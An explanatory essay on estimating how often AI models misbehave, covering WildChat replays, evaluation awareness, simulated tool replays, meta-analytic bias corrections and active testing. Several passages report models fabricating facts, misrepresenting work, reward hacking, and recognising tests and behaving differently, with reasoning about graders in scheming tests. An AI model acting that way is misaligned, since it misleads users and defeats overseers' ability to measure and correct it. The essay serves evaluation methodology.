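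Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the conversations without identifying details. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses this collection but otherwise follows much the same procedure. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, and the researchers compared the graded results with production rates.

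In 95% of cases, the estimate was within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to rank similar models with much confidence.

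WildChat collected conversations without selecting for failures, so its bias comes mainly from who took part and what they asked. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Current users give models longer tasks and more tools. Reweighting can't fully correct for this difference because the old conversations contain few examples of such work.

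The method was least accurate for the behaviors that matter most here. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closely connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in several steps: fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, lying about tools, misrepresented work, promises of background work and calculator hacking. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure can't describe a typical error, because a multiplicative error is never below 1 and the average for all misalignment categories was only 3.6. A few extreme misses probably inflated it. But the agentic categories were also significantly harder to predict in a separate statistical test.

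Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning, which can reveal uncertainty missing from its answer. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### Agreement with a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that creates artificial, often long conversations to draw out serious misbehavior such as deception or resistance to oversight.

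The two methods ranked their 11 shared models in almost the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary conversations, while Petri looks for dangerous behavior in invented ones.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, poor handling of uncertainty and excessive compliance. In that case, the agreement would provide little evidence about rare and serious failures. They don't know which explanation is right.

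Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. If developers steadily improve both kinds of behavior, newer models will rank above older ones on both tests, even if the tests measure different things. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. The judge is also an OpenAI model, so it may favor answers from other OpenAI models. An older OpenAI judge, o3, produced nearly the same ranking, but it could have the same bias.

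The result suggests that a selected or artificial set of prompts can sometimes rank models well even when the models' failure rates on it are far from those in ordinary use. It doesn't establish this for honesty, because the judge combined every kind of misbehavior into one score.

### When a model can recognize a test

Weighting a selected sample assumes that a model would behave the same way if it met the same item in ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model notices signs of a test and changes its behavior, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Let yᵢ(test) be 1 if the model fails on item i when it looks like a test, and yᵢ(use) be 1 if it fails on the same item in ordinary use. Even with perfect weights, the estimate will be off by

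mean of yᵢ(test) − mean of yᵢ(use)

Suppose a model misreports its work on 2% of real coding tasks but on only 0.5% of tasks it identifies as tests. An auditor who presents a representative set of tasks in an obvious test format will report 0.5%, even with more tasks or better sampling weights.

To measure how easily a model can recognize tests, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations in a fresh session and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

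Auditors can't reliably reweight for whether an item looks like a test, as they can for subject matter, because almost no traditional test items look real. OpenAI-Proof QA, a set of research questions, had the lowest detection rate, and even there GPT-5.2 classified only 4 of 360 conversations as real use. To match real traffic, those four would need about 95% of the total weight, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on them. In the tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), GPT-5.2 classified every conversation as a test. Realistic items therefore had an inclusion probability of zero, which weighting can't correct.

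A model can recognize a test without changing its answers. For example, knowing that a mathematics problem comes from a competition doesn't make it easier to solve. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked for reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight, which they call metagaming. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 1.5% of competition mathematics problems, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking. A monitoring model judged that this reasoning substantially influenced decisions in the scheming and reward hacking tests. It based that judgment on the reasoning alone, without an experiment that removed the signs of a test.

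Counting explicit remarks about being tested may also miss much of the problem. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a signal in the internal activity of six open-weight models that distinguished real users from AI evaluators. They found it using pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then tested whether it also separated WildChat prompts from those in MASK, an honesty benchmark that checks whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs. For every model, the signal at the best internal layer would correctly rank a random pair of prompts, one from each source, more than 70% of the time.

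At least 93.9% of each of these models' replies to MASK prompts didn't mention being tested, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. An auditor who discarded only the replies that mentioned a test would therefore keep many in which the model may have recognized one. However, separating the two sets of prompts doesn't prove that a model understood it was being tested, since the prompts also differed in style and subject. Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the evaluation-like signal made models mention tests more often, which suggests that the signal partly reflects such an understanding.

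*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models they were in real use didn't convince them, apparently because the wording of the prompts still suggested a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a way to find the source of such clues. It took tasks from real coding work at the UK's AI Security Institute and ran them in an evaluation environment. If a model recognizes a test there but not in the original work, the clues must come from the environment, because the tasks are the same.

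### Rewriting prompts to look like real use

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to remove the clues from the prompts themselves. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write seven more natural versions of each of 371 role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They kept whichever version scored most like real use on a measure of another model's internal activity. Six models then answered both the original and rewritten prompts, and other models classified the answers as honest, deceptive or refusals.

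On average, the share of honest answers rose by about 13 percentage points, deceptive answers fell by 25 points and refusals rose by 13. The changes varied widely:

| Model | Deceptive answers, original prompts | Deceptive answers, rewritten prompts | Change in honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 350 | 204 | +62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 336 | 204 | +49 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 205 | 97 | +117 |
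| GPT-4.1 | 234 | 147 | +19 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 342 | 258 | +29 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 291 | 281 | +5 |

Xiong and colleagues argue that benchmark scores are upper limits on how trustworthy models are, but their own results suggest the opposite, since the test-like prompts produced more deception. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they suspect a test, but a role-playing test can also make them look worse.

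However, the rewriting could change the task as well as the signs of a test. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who had missed a deadline and wanted to avoid blame, then had the manager ask what happened. Claude invented technical problems. In the rewritten version, a user who had missed a deadline asked what to tell the manager, and Claude advised honesty. A model could reasonably lie when playing a dishonest character and still advise a user to be honest.

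The size of the effect also suggests that the change of task mattered. Deception fell sharply in five of the six models, even though the measure classified only 26.4% of the rewritten prompts as realistic, up from 14.8% before rewriting. To isolate evaluation awareness, a researcher would have to keep the model in the same role and change only the clues that it is being tested.

### Replaying work that uses tools

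Replaying a real conversation avoids most of these artificial clues, but it is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services, and what it sees depends on what it did before. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses.

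A judge tested the imitation by trying to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the imitating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

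Newer models may be better at noticing what is still artificial in a replay. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The 0.76% figure isn't a perfect baseline because the original work came from several models. With GPT-6 Astra, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, somewhat less often than in the earlier test.

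GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior on these tasks, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Less serious flags, including those for deception and concealed uncertainty, also became rarer. When OpenAI considered only tasks on which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation, serious flags fell by about 57%, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement. The models may still have been aware of an evaluation without showing it in their reasoning, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehavior.

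## Meta-analytic corrections that read bias from the pattern of published results

An auditor who can't replay conversations could try the corrections that meta-analysts use for publication bias. Each method tests for a pattern that this bias leaves in published results and relies on an assumption about the unpublished ones.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2, and journals accept only estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. (The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's chance error.) A large study with a standard error of 0.05 needs an estimate of only 0.10, so journals will nearly always accept it. A small study with a standard error of 0.3 needs an estimate of 0.59, about three times the true effect, so every such study that is published overestimates the effect.

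A funnel plot makes publication bias visible by showing each study as a point, with its estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and with the most precise studies at the top. Without selection, the points scatter evenly around the true effect and spread out toward the bottom, like an upside-down funnel. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* explains that publication bias empties the lower left of the plot, where small studies with unimpressive results would be.

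People are poor at judging the shape by eye. In simulations, Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, found that two measures designed to imitate a visual check often raised false alarms and often missed real bias, unless the number of studies was very large. *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997) introduced a formal alternative, now known as Egger's regression:

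estimate / SE = a + b × (1 / SE)

Here SE is the study's standard error. If small and large studies report the same effect on average, a is zero, and if small studies report larger effects, a is positive.

A positive *a* can have causes other than publication bias. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, warns against equating asymmetry with publication bias, since small studies may differ from large ones in whom they recruit or how well they are designed. Copas and Lozada, in *Asymptotic Approximations for the Radial Plot in Meta Analysis*, show that the test also finds asymmetry too often when chance errors in the estimates are correlated with errors in their standard errors. This problem is especially serious for error rates.

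### Trim-and-fill and PET-PEESE

Trim-and-fill is a method for restoring the missing part of the funnel. It estimates how many studies on one side have no counterpart on the other, removes them, recalculates the center, and repeats these steps until the estimated number stops changing. It then puts the removed studies back and adds a mirror image of each around the final center. If that center is 0.2 and the removed studies were at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, it adds imaginary studies at −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. The method assumes that the complete funnel would be symmetrical and that the missing studies are the ones with the most extreme results in the unwelcome direction.

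PET-PEESE fits a line to the funnel instead. Multiplying Egger's equation by the standard error gives the first of its two regressions, the precision-effect test (PET), and squaring the standard error gives the second (PEESE):

PET: estimate = b + a × SE

PEESE: estimate = b + c × SE²

Both weight each study by 1/SE². The corrected effect is b, the estimate the line predicts for an imaginary study so large that its standard error is zero.

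PET is right when the treatment does nothing. If journals accept only significant positive results, the average published estimate is then about 2.34 standard errors, which is a straight line through zero. With a true effect of 0.5, the exaggeration is negligible at a standard error of 0.1, about 0.10 at 0.2 and about 0.30 at 0.3. This is a curve, and PEESE fits it better. The usual rule is to start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET's corrected effect differs from zero with a p-value below 0.10. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.)

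The rule can give odd results. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) applied it to nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem claimed to show that people can sense future events. PET gave a significant effect of −0.18, in the opposite direction to Bem's claim. Because that result was significant, the rule switched to PEESE, which gave 0.02.

PET-PEESE attributes any relationship between estimates and standard errors to publication bias. *Simulation Models for Aggregated Data Meta-Analysis* (2020) tested the method on cases where the two were related for another reason. The method failed to correct for publication bias when that relationship was negative, because the relationship masked the bias, and overcorrected when it was positive.

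### Methods based on p-values

P-curve uses only the distribution of the significant p-values. If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so 20% of those below 0.05 should also be below 0.01. If studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, that share should be about 74%. An analyst can work backward from the observed distribution to the size of the effect. This works if a result with p = 0.04 is as likely to be published as one with p = 0.001, and if researchers haven't p-hacked, meaning adjusted their analyses until the p-value fell below 0.05.

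Selection models use all the published results and estimate how strongly journals prefer the significant ones. In the version that Jack Vevea and Larry Hedges developed in the 1990s, the probability density of a published estimate y is proportional to

w(p) × normal density of y, with mean μ and variance τ² + SE²

The true effects have mean μ and vary between studies with standard deviation τ. In the simplest case, the weight w(p) is 1 for significant results and ω for all others. The analyst finds the values of μ, τ and ω that best fit the published estimates. If ω is 0.25, significant results are four times as likely to be published as other results, so 1/ω is a kind of selection ratio for significant results rather than wrong answers.

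Estimates of ω depend largely on a break in the distribution of results. Chance errors vary smoothly, so if a literature has 40 results just above the significance threshold and 10 just below it, about three-quarters of the results just below are probably missing. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) presents a way to check for such breaks, which typically occur at the significance threshold or at zero, where results change from favorable to unfavorable.

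Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, showed how to estimate the chance that each kind of result is published, either from a collection of published studies alone or by comparing published studies with systematic replications. The two methods gave similar estimates where both kinds of data were available. Replications are the stronger evidence because researchers report them whatever they find.

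A corrected estimate can depend on which form of selection the correction assumes. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) reanalyzed studies of "power posing", the idea that an expansive posture makes people feel or act more powerful. The estimated average effect was 0.48 without correction, 0.17 assuming p-hacking and −0.06 assuming that journals had withheld nonsignificant results. An extreme result in one study may have contributed to the negative estimate.

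### The Copas model

The statistician John Copas adapted a method that the economist James Heckman had developed in the 1970s for problems such as estimating wages, which researchers can observe only for people who have jobs. The Copas model has one equation for a study's result and another for its tendency to reach print:

estimate = μ + SE × ε

tendency = γ₀ + γ₁ / SE + δ

A study appears if its tendency is above zero. The chance errors ε and δ each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If γ₁ is positive, precise studies are more likely to appear. If ρ is positive, so are studies that happen to overestimate the effect. Published estimates then exceed μ by an average of

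ρ × SE × φ(u) / Φ(u), where u = γ₀ + γ₁ / SE

Here Φ(u) is the study's chance of appearing and φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u. If ρ is 0.8, a small study with a standard error of 0.3 and a 30% chance of appearing overstates the effect by 0.28 on average, while a large study with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% chance overstates it by only 0.004.

Heckman could estimate the second equation because surveys also describe people without jobs. A meta-analyst has no such record of unpublished studies, and the published ones contain little information about γ₀ and γ₁, so analysts usually try a range of values. Almalik and Zhan (2020), in *Copas' method is sensitive to different mechanisms of publication bias*, point out that earlier simulations had tested the model under only one form of selection. They found that its performance changed under others. *A Robust Bayesian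 Copas Selection Model for Quantifying and Correcting Publication Bias* (2020) makes the model less sensitive to outlying studies and avoids approximations that hold only for large numbers of studies.

### Averaging over several models

These methods can give different estimates, so an analyst can choose the one that gives a preferred answer. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) avoids this choice by fitting many models and averaging their estimates, weighting each model by how well it predicted the data. For example, one model might assume no publication bias and estimate an effect of 0.4, while another assumes bias and estimates 0.1. If they start with equal weight and the second predicted the data three times as well, their weights become 25% and 75%, and the average estimate is 0.175.

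The version that Bartoš, Maier and colleagues introduced contains 36 models. Of these, 24 are selection models, eight use PET or PEESE and four assume no publication bias. Half the models in each group assume no effect.

The answer still depends on which models the ensemble includes, because averaging won't fix the error if every model misdescribes the selection. An earlier version modeled only two kinds of selection, both of which treated positive and negative results alike. On Bem's experiments, its models with an effect predicted the data 98 times as well as its models without one, which would be strong evidence that people can sense the future. Adding four kinds of selection that favor positive results reduced this ratio to 1.9. With PET and PEESE included as well, it was 0.48, slightly favoring no effect.

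### How well the corrections work in their own field

Large replication projects provide one test of these corrections, since they publish their results whatever they find. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues compared corrected meta-analyses with replications of the same 15 psychological effects. Simulations provide another, because the analyst knows the true effect. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) describes a public benchmark, launched in 2025, to which anyone can add methods and simulated data. The benchmark's *Complete Results* page covers 1,665 simulated conditions. The table combines the two tests.

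| Method | Average estimate relative to replications | Typical error against replications | Simulated 95% intervals that contained the truth | False positives in simulations with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (random effects) | 2.6 times | 0.31 | 46% | 62% |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 times | 0.26 | 54% | 59% |
| Selection model with one threshold | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 73% | 28% |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 0.26 | 63% | 27% |
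| RoBMA | 1.2 times | 0.16 | 80% | 10% |

Trim-and-fill barely helped on either test. PET-PEESE removed most of the average exaggeration, but its errors on individual topics were nearly as large as those of uncorrected meta-analysis, because it sometimes corrected far too much and sometimes too little. P-curve, which isn't in the table because it produces no intervals, overstated the replicated effects by a factor of 2.4. In the simulations, intervals from the more flexible of Andrews and Kasy's two models contained the true effect almost as often as RoBMA's did, but the model produced no estimate for 10 of the 15 real topics. The rankings don't include the Copas model.

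RoBMA did best overall, partly because its results were often inconclusive. It found no compelling evidence either way for 12 of the 15 psychological effects. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time, and it overcorrected in simulations with heavy p-hacking. František Bartoš leads both the RoBMA paper and the benchmark, but the simulated data follow designs that other researchers had already published, which limits how far he could have favored his own method.

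Rankings also depend on whether the goal is to reduce average bias or overall error. Of 19 methods, PET-PEESE ranks third on average bias but ninth on overall error, while trim-and-fill ranks 14th on average bias and sixth on overall error. The method that ranks first on average bias concentrates on studies with at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect, as *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains.

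The methods also disagree on real data. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), the average effect before correction was −0.140. PEESE changed this estimate considerably, while a selection model changed it much less and didn't reject the hypothesis of no publication bias. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, suggest that such corrections often disappoint because each has to infer the strength of selection from the same few studies it is correcting.

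### Why the methods fail on benchmark error rates

These results come from the problem the methods were designed for, in which many studies estimate related effects and a study's chance of being published depends on its significance or precision. Honesty benchmarks meet neither condition. They contain different questions, so they don't share a common error rate, and their developers select individual questions rather than finished studies.

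That kind of selection doesn't show up in a funnel plot. Suppose a model gets 10% of ordinary questions wrong, and three benchmarks with 400, 1,000 and 4,000 questions all use a filter that raises its error rate to 50%. The standard errors are 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points, but the error rate is about 50% on all three. PET will fit a flat line, which indicates no bias, and give a corrected error rate of about 50%.

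The correction can even make the estimate worse. Suppose the model's error rate is 40% on a benchmark of 400 questions and 60% on a more strictly filtered one of 4,000. PET's line then rises toward the larger benchmark, and extending it to a standard error of zero gives a corrected error rate of 69%, which is further from the true 10% than either benchmark's result.

A benchmark's size does not reveal how strict its filter was. A stricter filter leaves fewer questions from the same pool, but authors can keep writing candidates until they have enough. A benchmark of 1,000 questions may be what remains of 1,200 candidates or of 50,000, and its error rate has the same standard error in both cases. It would be useful for authors to disclose the size of the original pool, because no meta-analytic method can infer it from the published score.

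Methods based on p-values have a different problem because they need a null hypothesis, and the obvious one for an error rate is that the model never errs. A 5% error rate on 1,000 questions is seven standard errors above zero, and a 50% rate is 32, so every benchmark result is highly significant. P-curve would show only that the model makes mistakes, and a selection model would have no nonsignificant results from which to estimate ω. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe saw a related method behave erratically in simulations for much the same reason.

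Medical reviewers face this problem when they combine proportions, such as the share of patients who have a complication. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* recommends against funnel plots and Egger's regression for such data, because there is no agreed definition of a "positive" proportion that journals would prefer. *Magnitude of standard precautions practices among healthcare workers in health facilities* acknowledges this advice but still applies Egger's regression and trim-and-fill, and reports that studies are missing.

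Heckman's idea, which underlies the Copas model, would also work on individual questions. One equation would describe whether the language model gets a question wrong, and the other whether the question enters the benchmark. But estimating the second equation properly requires information about the discarded questions, and an auditor who had those questions could simply put them to the language model and grade the answers.

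### A lopsided funnel without selection

Even if benchmark authors did no filtering at all, a funnel plot of error rates could suggest that they had. The standard error of an error rate p on n questions is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a measured error rate depends on the rate itself as well as on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, it is 0.7 percentage points at a 5% error rate and 1.6 points at 50%. Higher error rates in this range therefore come with larger standard errors, which is the pattern that analysts using Egger's regression or PET attribute to publication bias.

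Suppose a model's error rates on five unfiltered benchmarks of 1,000 questions each are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 50%, because the benchmarks cover subjects of different difficulty. The average is 24%, and nobody has hidden any results. Even so, PET and PEESE give impossible corrected error rates of −25% and −5%, respectively.

Converting the rates to log-odds doesn't solve the problem. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis*, a review that took this approach, gives the standard error for r events among n cases as √(1/r + 1/(n − r)). On this scale the relationship runs in the opposite direction:

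| Error rate on 1,000 questions | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.06 |

The funnel now leans the other way, because the lowest error rates have the largest standard errors. An auditor could therefore reverse the apparent bias by changing the scale. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* (Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar artifact in a measure common in animal research.

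Plotting log-odds against the number of questions removes the artifact, since the number of questions doesn't depend on how many the model gets wrong. The new plot would be symmetrical without publication bias, but it would also be symmetrical if every author had used the same strict filter, so the method still can't detect a shared filter.

### Where the methods carry over

The corrections make more sense when many papers estimate the same effect. Suppose 20 research groups test whether a type of training makes models lie less often. The natural null hypothesis is that the training makes no difference, and groups that find no effect may never write up their results, which is ordinary publication bias.

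Researchers already use these methods on related questions. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI's effect on math learning, used RoBMA and found weak evidence against publication bias. The corrected effect was 0.50, a moderate benefit, but the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), Egger's regression indicated asymmetry, but trim-and-fill found no missing studies. The paper attributes the disagreement to the small number of studies and the large differences between them, and concludes that the risk of publication bias is low. With so few studies, though, neither test could have ruled out publication bias.

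These methods could work less well for research on language models. If all 20 groups tested their training on the 1,500 items of MASK, they would have nearly the same standard error, about 1.6 percentage points for the difference between two models that each lie about a quarter of the time. PET-PEESE would then have almost no range of precision from which to extrapolate. A selection model doesn't require such a range, but the analyst has to know the threshold for publication. Machine-learning researchers may decide what to publish by whether a method beats the previous best score, not by whether p is below 0.05.

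A single paper may also report the same training method on a dozen models. Those results share a test set and a research team, so they provide less evidence than a dozen independent studies would. *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* extends RoBMA to handle several related estimates from each study, so it suits these papers better than the original version.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, applied PET-PEESE to language models. They collected the design choices and benchmark scores of 92 openly available models and asked which choices went with better performance. For each choice, such as a particular way of encoding word order, they estimated the difference in accuracy between models with and without it on each of six benchmarks, controlling for model size and the amount of training data. They then ran PET-PEESE on the six differences.

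The corrected effects were small. One common way of encoding word order was associated with a gain of 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2). A memory-saving form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, was associated with a gain of 3.4 points (0.6 to 6.3). Liu and colleagues concluded that such choices matter less than a model's size and training data.

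Six estimates are too few for this method. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues cite simulations in which PET-PEESE was especially unreliable with 10 or fewer estimates, and a straight line fitted to six points can change a lot when one point moves. Egger's regression showed significant asymmetry for five of the 10 design choices. Publication bias is unlikely to have caused it, because Liu and colleagues calculated all six differences themselves and used all of them, so no journal or developer could have hidden the unimpressive ones. Real variation between the benchmarks is a more likely cause.

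Selection could have occurred earlier, when developers decided which models to release. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't correct for unreported designs that performed badly. Their analysis is therefore more a check on noisy estimates than a correction for missing models.

### When developers choose which results to publish

When developers report only favorable results, they create publication bias that a selection model could, in principle, detect. Suppose an auditor collects several hundred published comparisons between new models and their predecessors and divides each difference by its standard error. If 40 of the results fall just above zero and only 10 just below, developers have probably left out about three-quarters of the slightly unfavorable ones, because nothing about the models themselves should cause a sudden break at zero. The auditor could then estimate the average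 improvement with the missing results restored, which would correct for selective reporting but not for the developers' choice of questions.

The method fails when a developer publishes only its best result, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These scores measure what users prefer, not how honest the models are, but developers could also publish only their best honesty scores.

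Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and 10 from Google between January and March. They found none from academic laboratories.

If N versions are equally good, luck alone will put the best score above the true one by an average of

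c(N) × SE

where c(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for 10 and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of about 10.5 points, the best of two identical versions would score about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 16 and the best of 27 about 21.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

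Only part of the advantage is bias, since a version that scores higher may really be better. If the true scores of 10 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would score about 35 points above the average version, and 7 or 8 of those points would be luck. The rest would be a real difference if the developer released the version it had tested, which Singh and colleagues note the site didn't guarantee. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the formula.

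A reader who knew how many versions a developer had tested, and how much their scores varied, could subtract the increase expected from luck. Readers can't get either number from the published score alone, and one score can't form a funnel or show a break at zero. Singh and colleagues had identified many of the private versions but couldn't see their final scores. They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once.

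## Corrections that use a random sample, known weights or an assumed degree of selection

An auditor can't tell from published scores alone how strongly benchmark authors favored questions that models got wrong, so correcting the scores requires other information. This could be the mix of questions people actually ask, a random sample of answers, or a record of each item's chance of selection. An auditor with none of these can still work out how strong the selection would have to be to change a conclusion.

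### Reweighting by topic and difficulty

Post-stratification sorts the sampled items into groups, called strata, and gives each group the weight it has in the target population. If Wₕ is group h's share of the target population and eₕ is the model's error rate on the sampled items in that group, then

estimated error rate = Σ Wₕ × eₕ

Suppose a model gets 5% of geography questions and 20% of law questions wrong, and users ask four geography questions for every law question. Its error rate on users' questions is 8%. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give 12.5%, and reweighting the results to match the users' mix would correct this to 8%.

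Reweighting can't correct for selection within a group. If wrong answers were also ten times as likely as right ones to enter the benchmark, its error rates would be 34% for geography and 71% for law, or 53% overall. Reweighting would lower the overall rate only to 42%, about five times the true rate. It also fails if the sample has no items from one of the groups.

Grouping items by difficulty can remove more of the bias. In the earlier example of a filter that kept mostly hard questions, fresh answers had an error rate of 43%. Weighting the easy and hard groups equally, as in the full set of questions, returns the estimate to the true rate of 27.5%. Applying the same weights to the answers used for filtering gives 40%, because the filter favored wrong answers within each group.

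*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses this correction when rewriting benchmark prompts in different people's writing styles. Some prompts yield no usable rewrite, so the rewritten set can have a different mix of difficulty. The method sorts the original prompts into ten groups by the average score of all the models tested, then restores each group's original share. This is possible because all the original prompts are still available. An auditor of a published benchmark usually doesn't have the discarded questions, and would have to grade many answers before sorting users' questions by models' scores.

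A finer version, importance weighting, weights each item by how common its features are in the target population relative to the sample. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method usually assumes items with the same features have the same chance of error in the sample and the population. A filter that keeps wrong answers because they are wrong violates this assumption, no matter how many features the auditor records.

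Reweighting may matter less for rankings than for scores. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted results for 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects. It compared equal weights for all subjects, weights proportional to the number of questions, and a version that doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking didn't. However, these changes in weighting are fairly mild, and MMLU tests knowledge, so a ranking by honesty could be less stable.

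### What a random sample costs

A random sample of users' conversations removes the need to guess at how the items were selected, but it is expensive when errors are rare. To estimate an error rate p to within d with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

answers. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.003², or about 4,200. If each answer takes ten minutes to check, the audit takes about 700 hours and finds about 42 errors. Estimating a rate of 0.1% with the same relative precision, to within 0.03 points, would take about 43,000 answers.

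### Active testing

An auditor can check fewer answers by concentrating on those most likely to be wrong, as long as they record each answer's chance of selection. This is called active testing. Suppose 1% of all answers are wrong, and a cheap warning sign picks out a suspicious tenth of the answers that contains 90% of the errors. The error rate is then 9% in the suspicious group and 0.11% in the rest. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides the checks in proportion to

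group size × standard deviation of the outcome in the group

In this case, about half of the checks go to the suspicious tenth. Roughly 1,500 checks then give the same precision as 4,200 random ones. But the 750 or so checks outside that tenth will probably find one error or none, so the usual formula for the margin of error would be unreliable.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, let a second, cheaper model guide the choice. This surrogate model predicts the right answer to every item in a pool, and items on which it expects the tested model to do badly have a higher chance of selection. A plain average of the results would overstate the tested model's errors, so each selected item gets the weight

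v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of items the auditor will check, m is the item's place in the order of selection, and q is its chance of selection at that step. If all the remaining items are equally likely to come next, every weight is 1. If M is much smaller than N, the weight is close to 1/(Nq), which is ordinary inverse-probability weighting.

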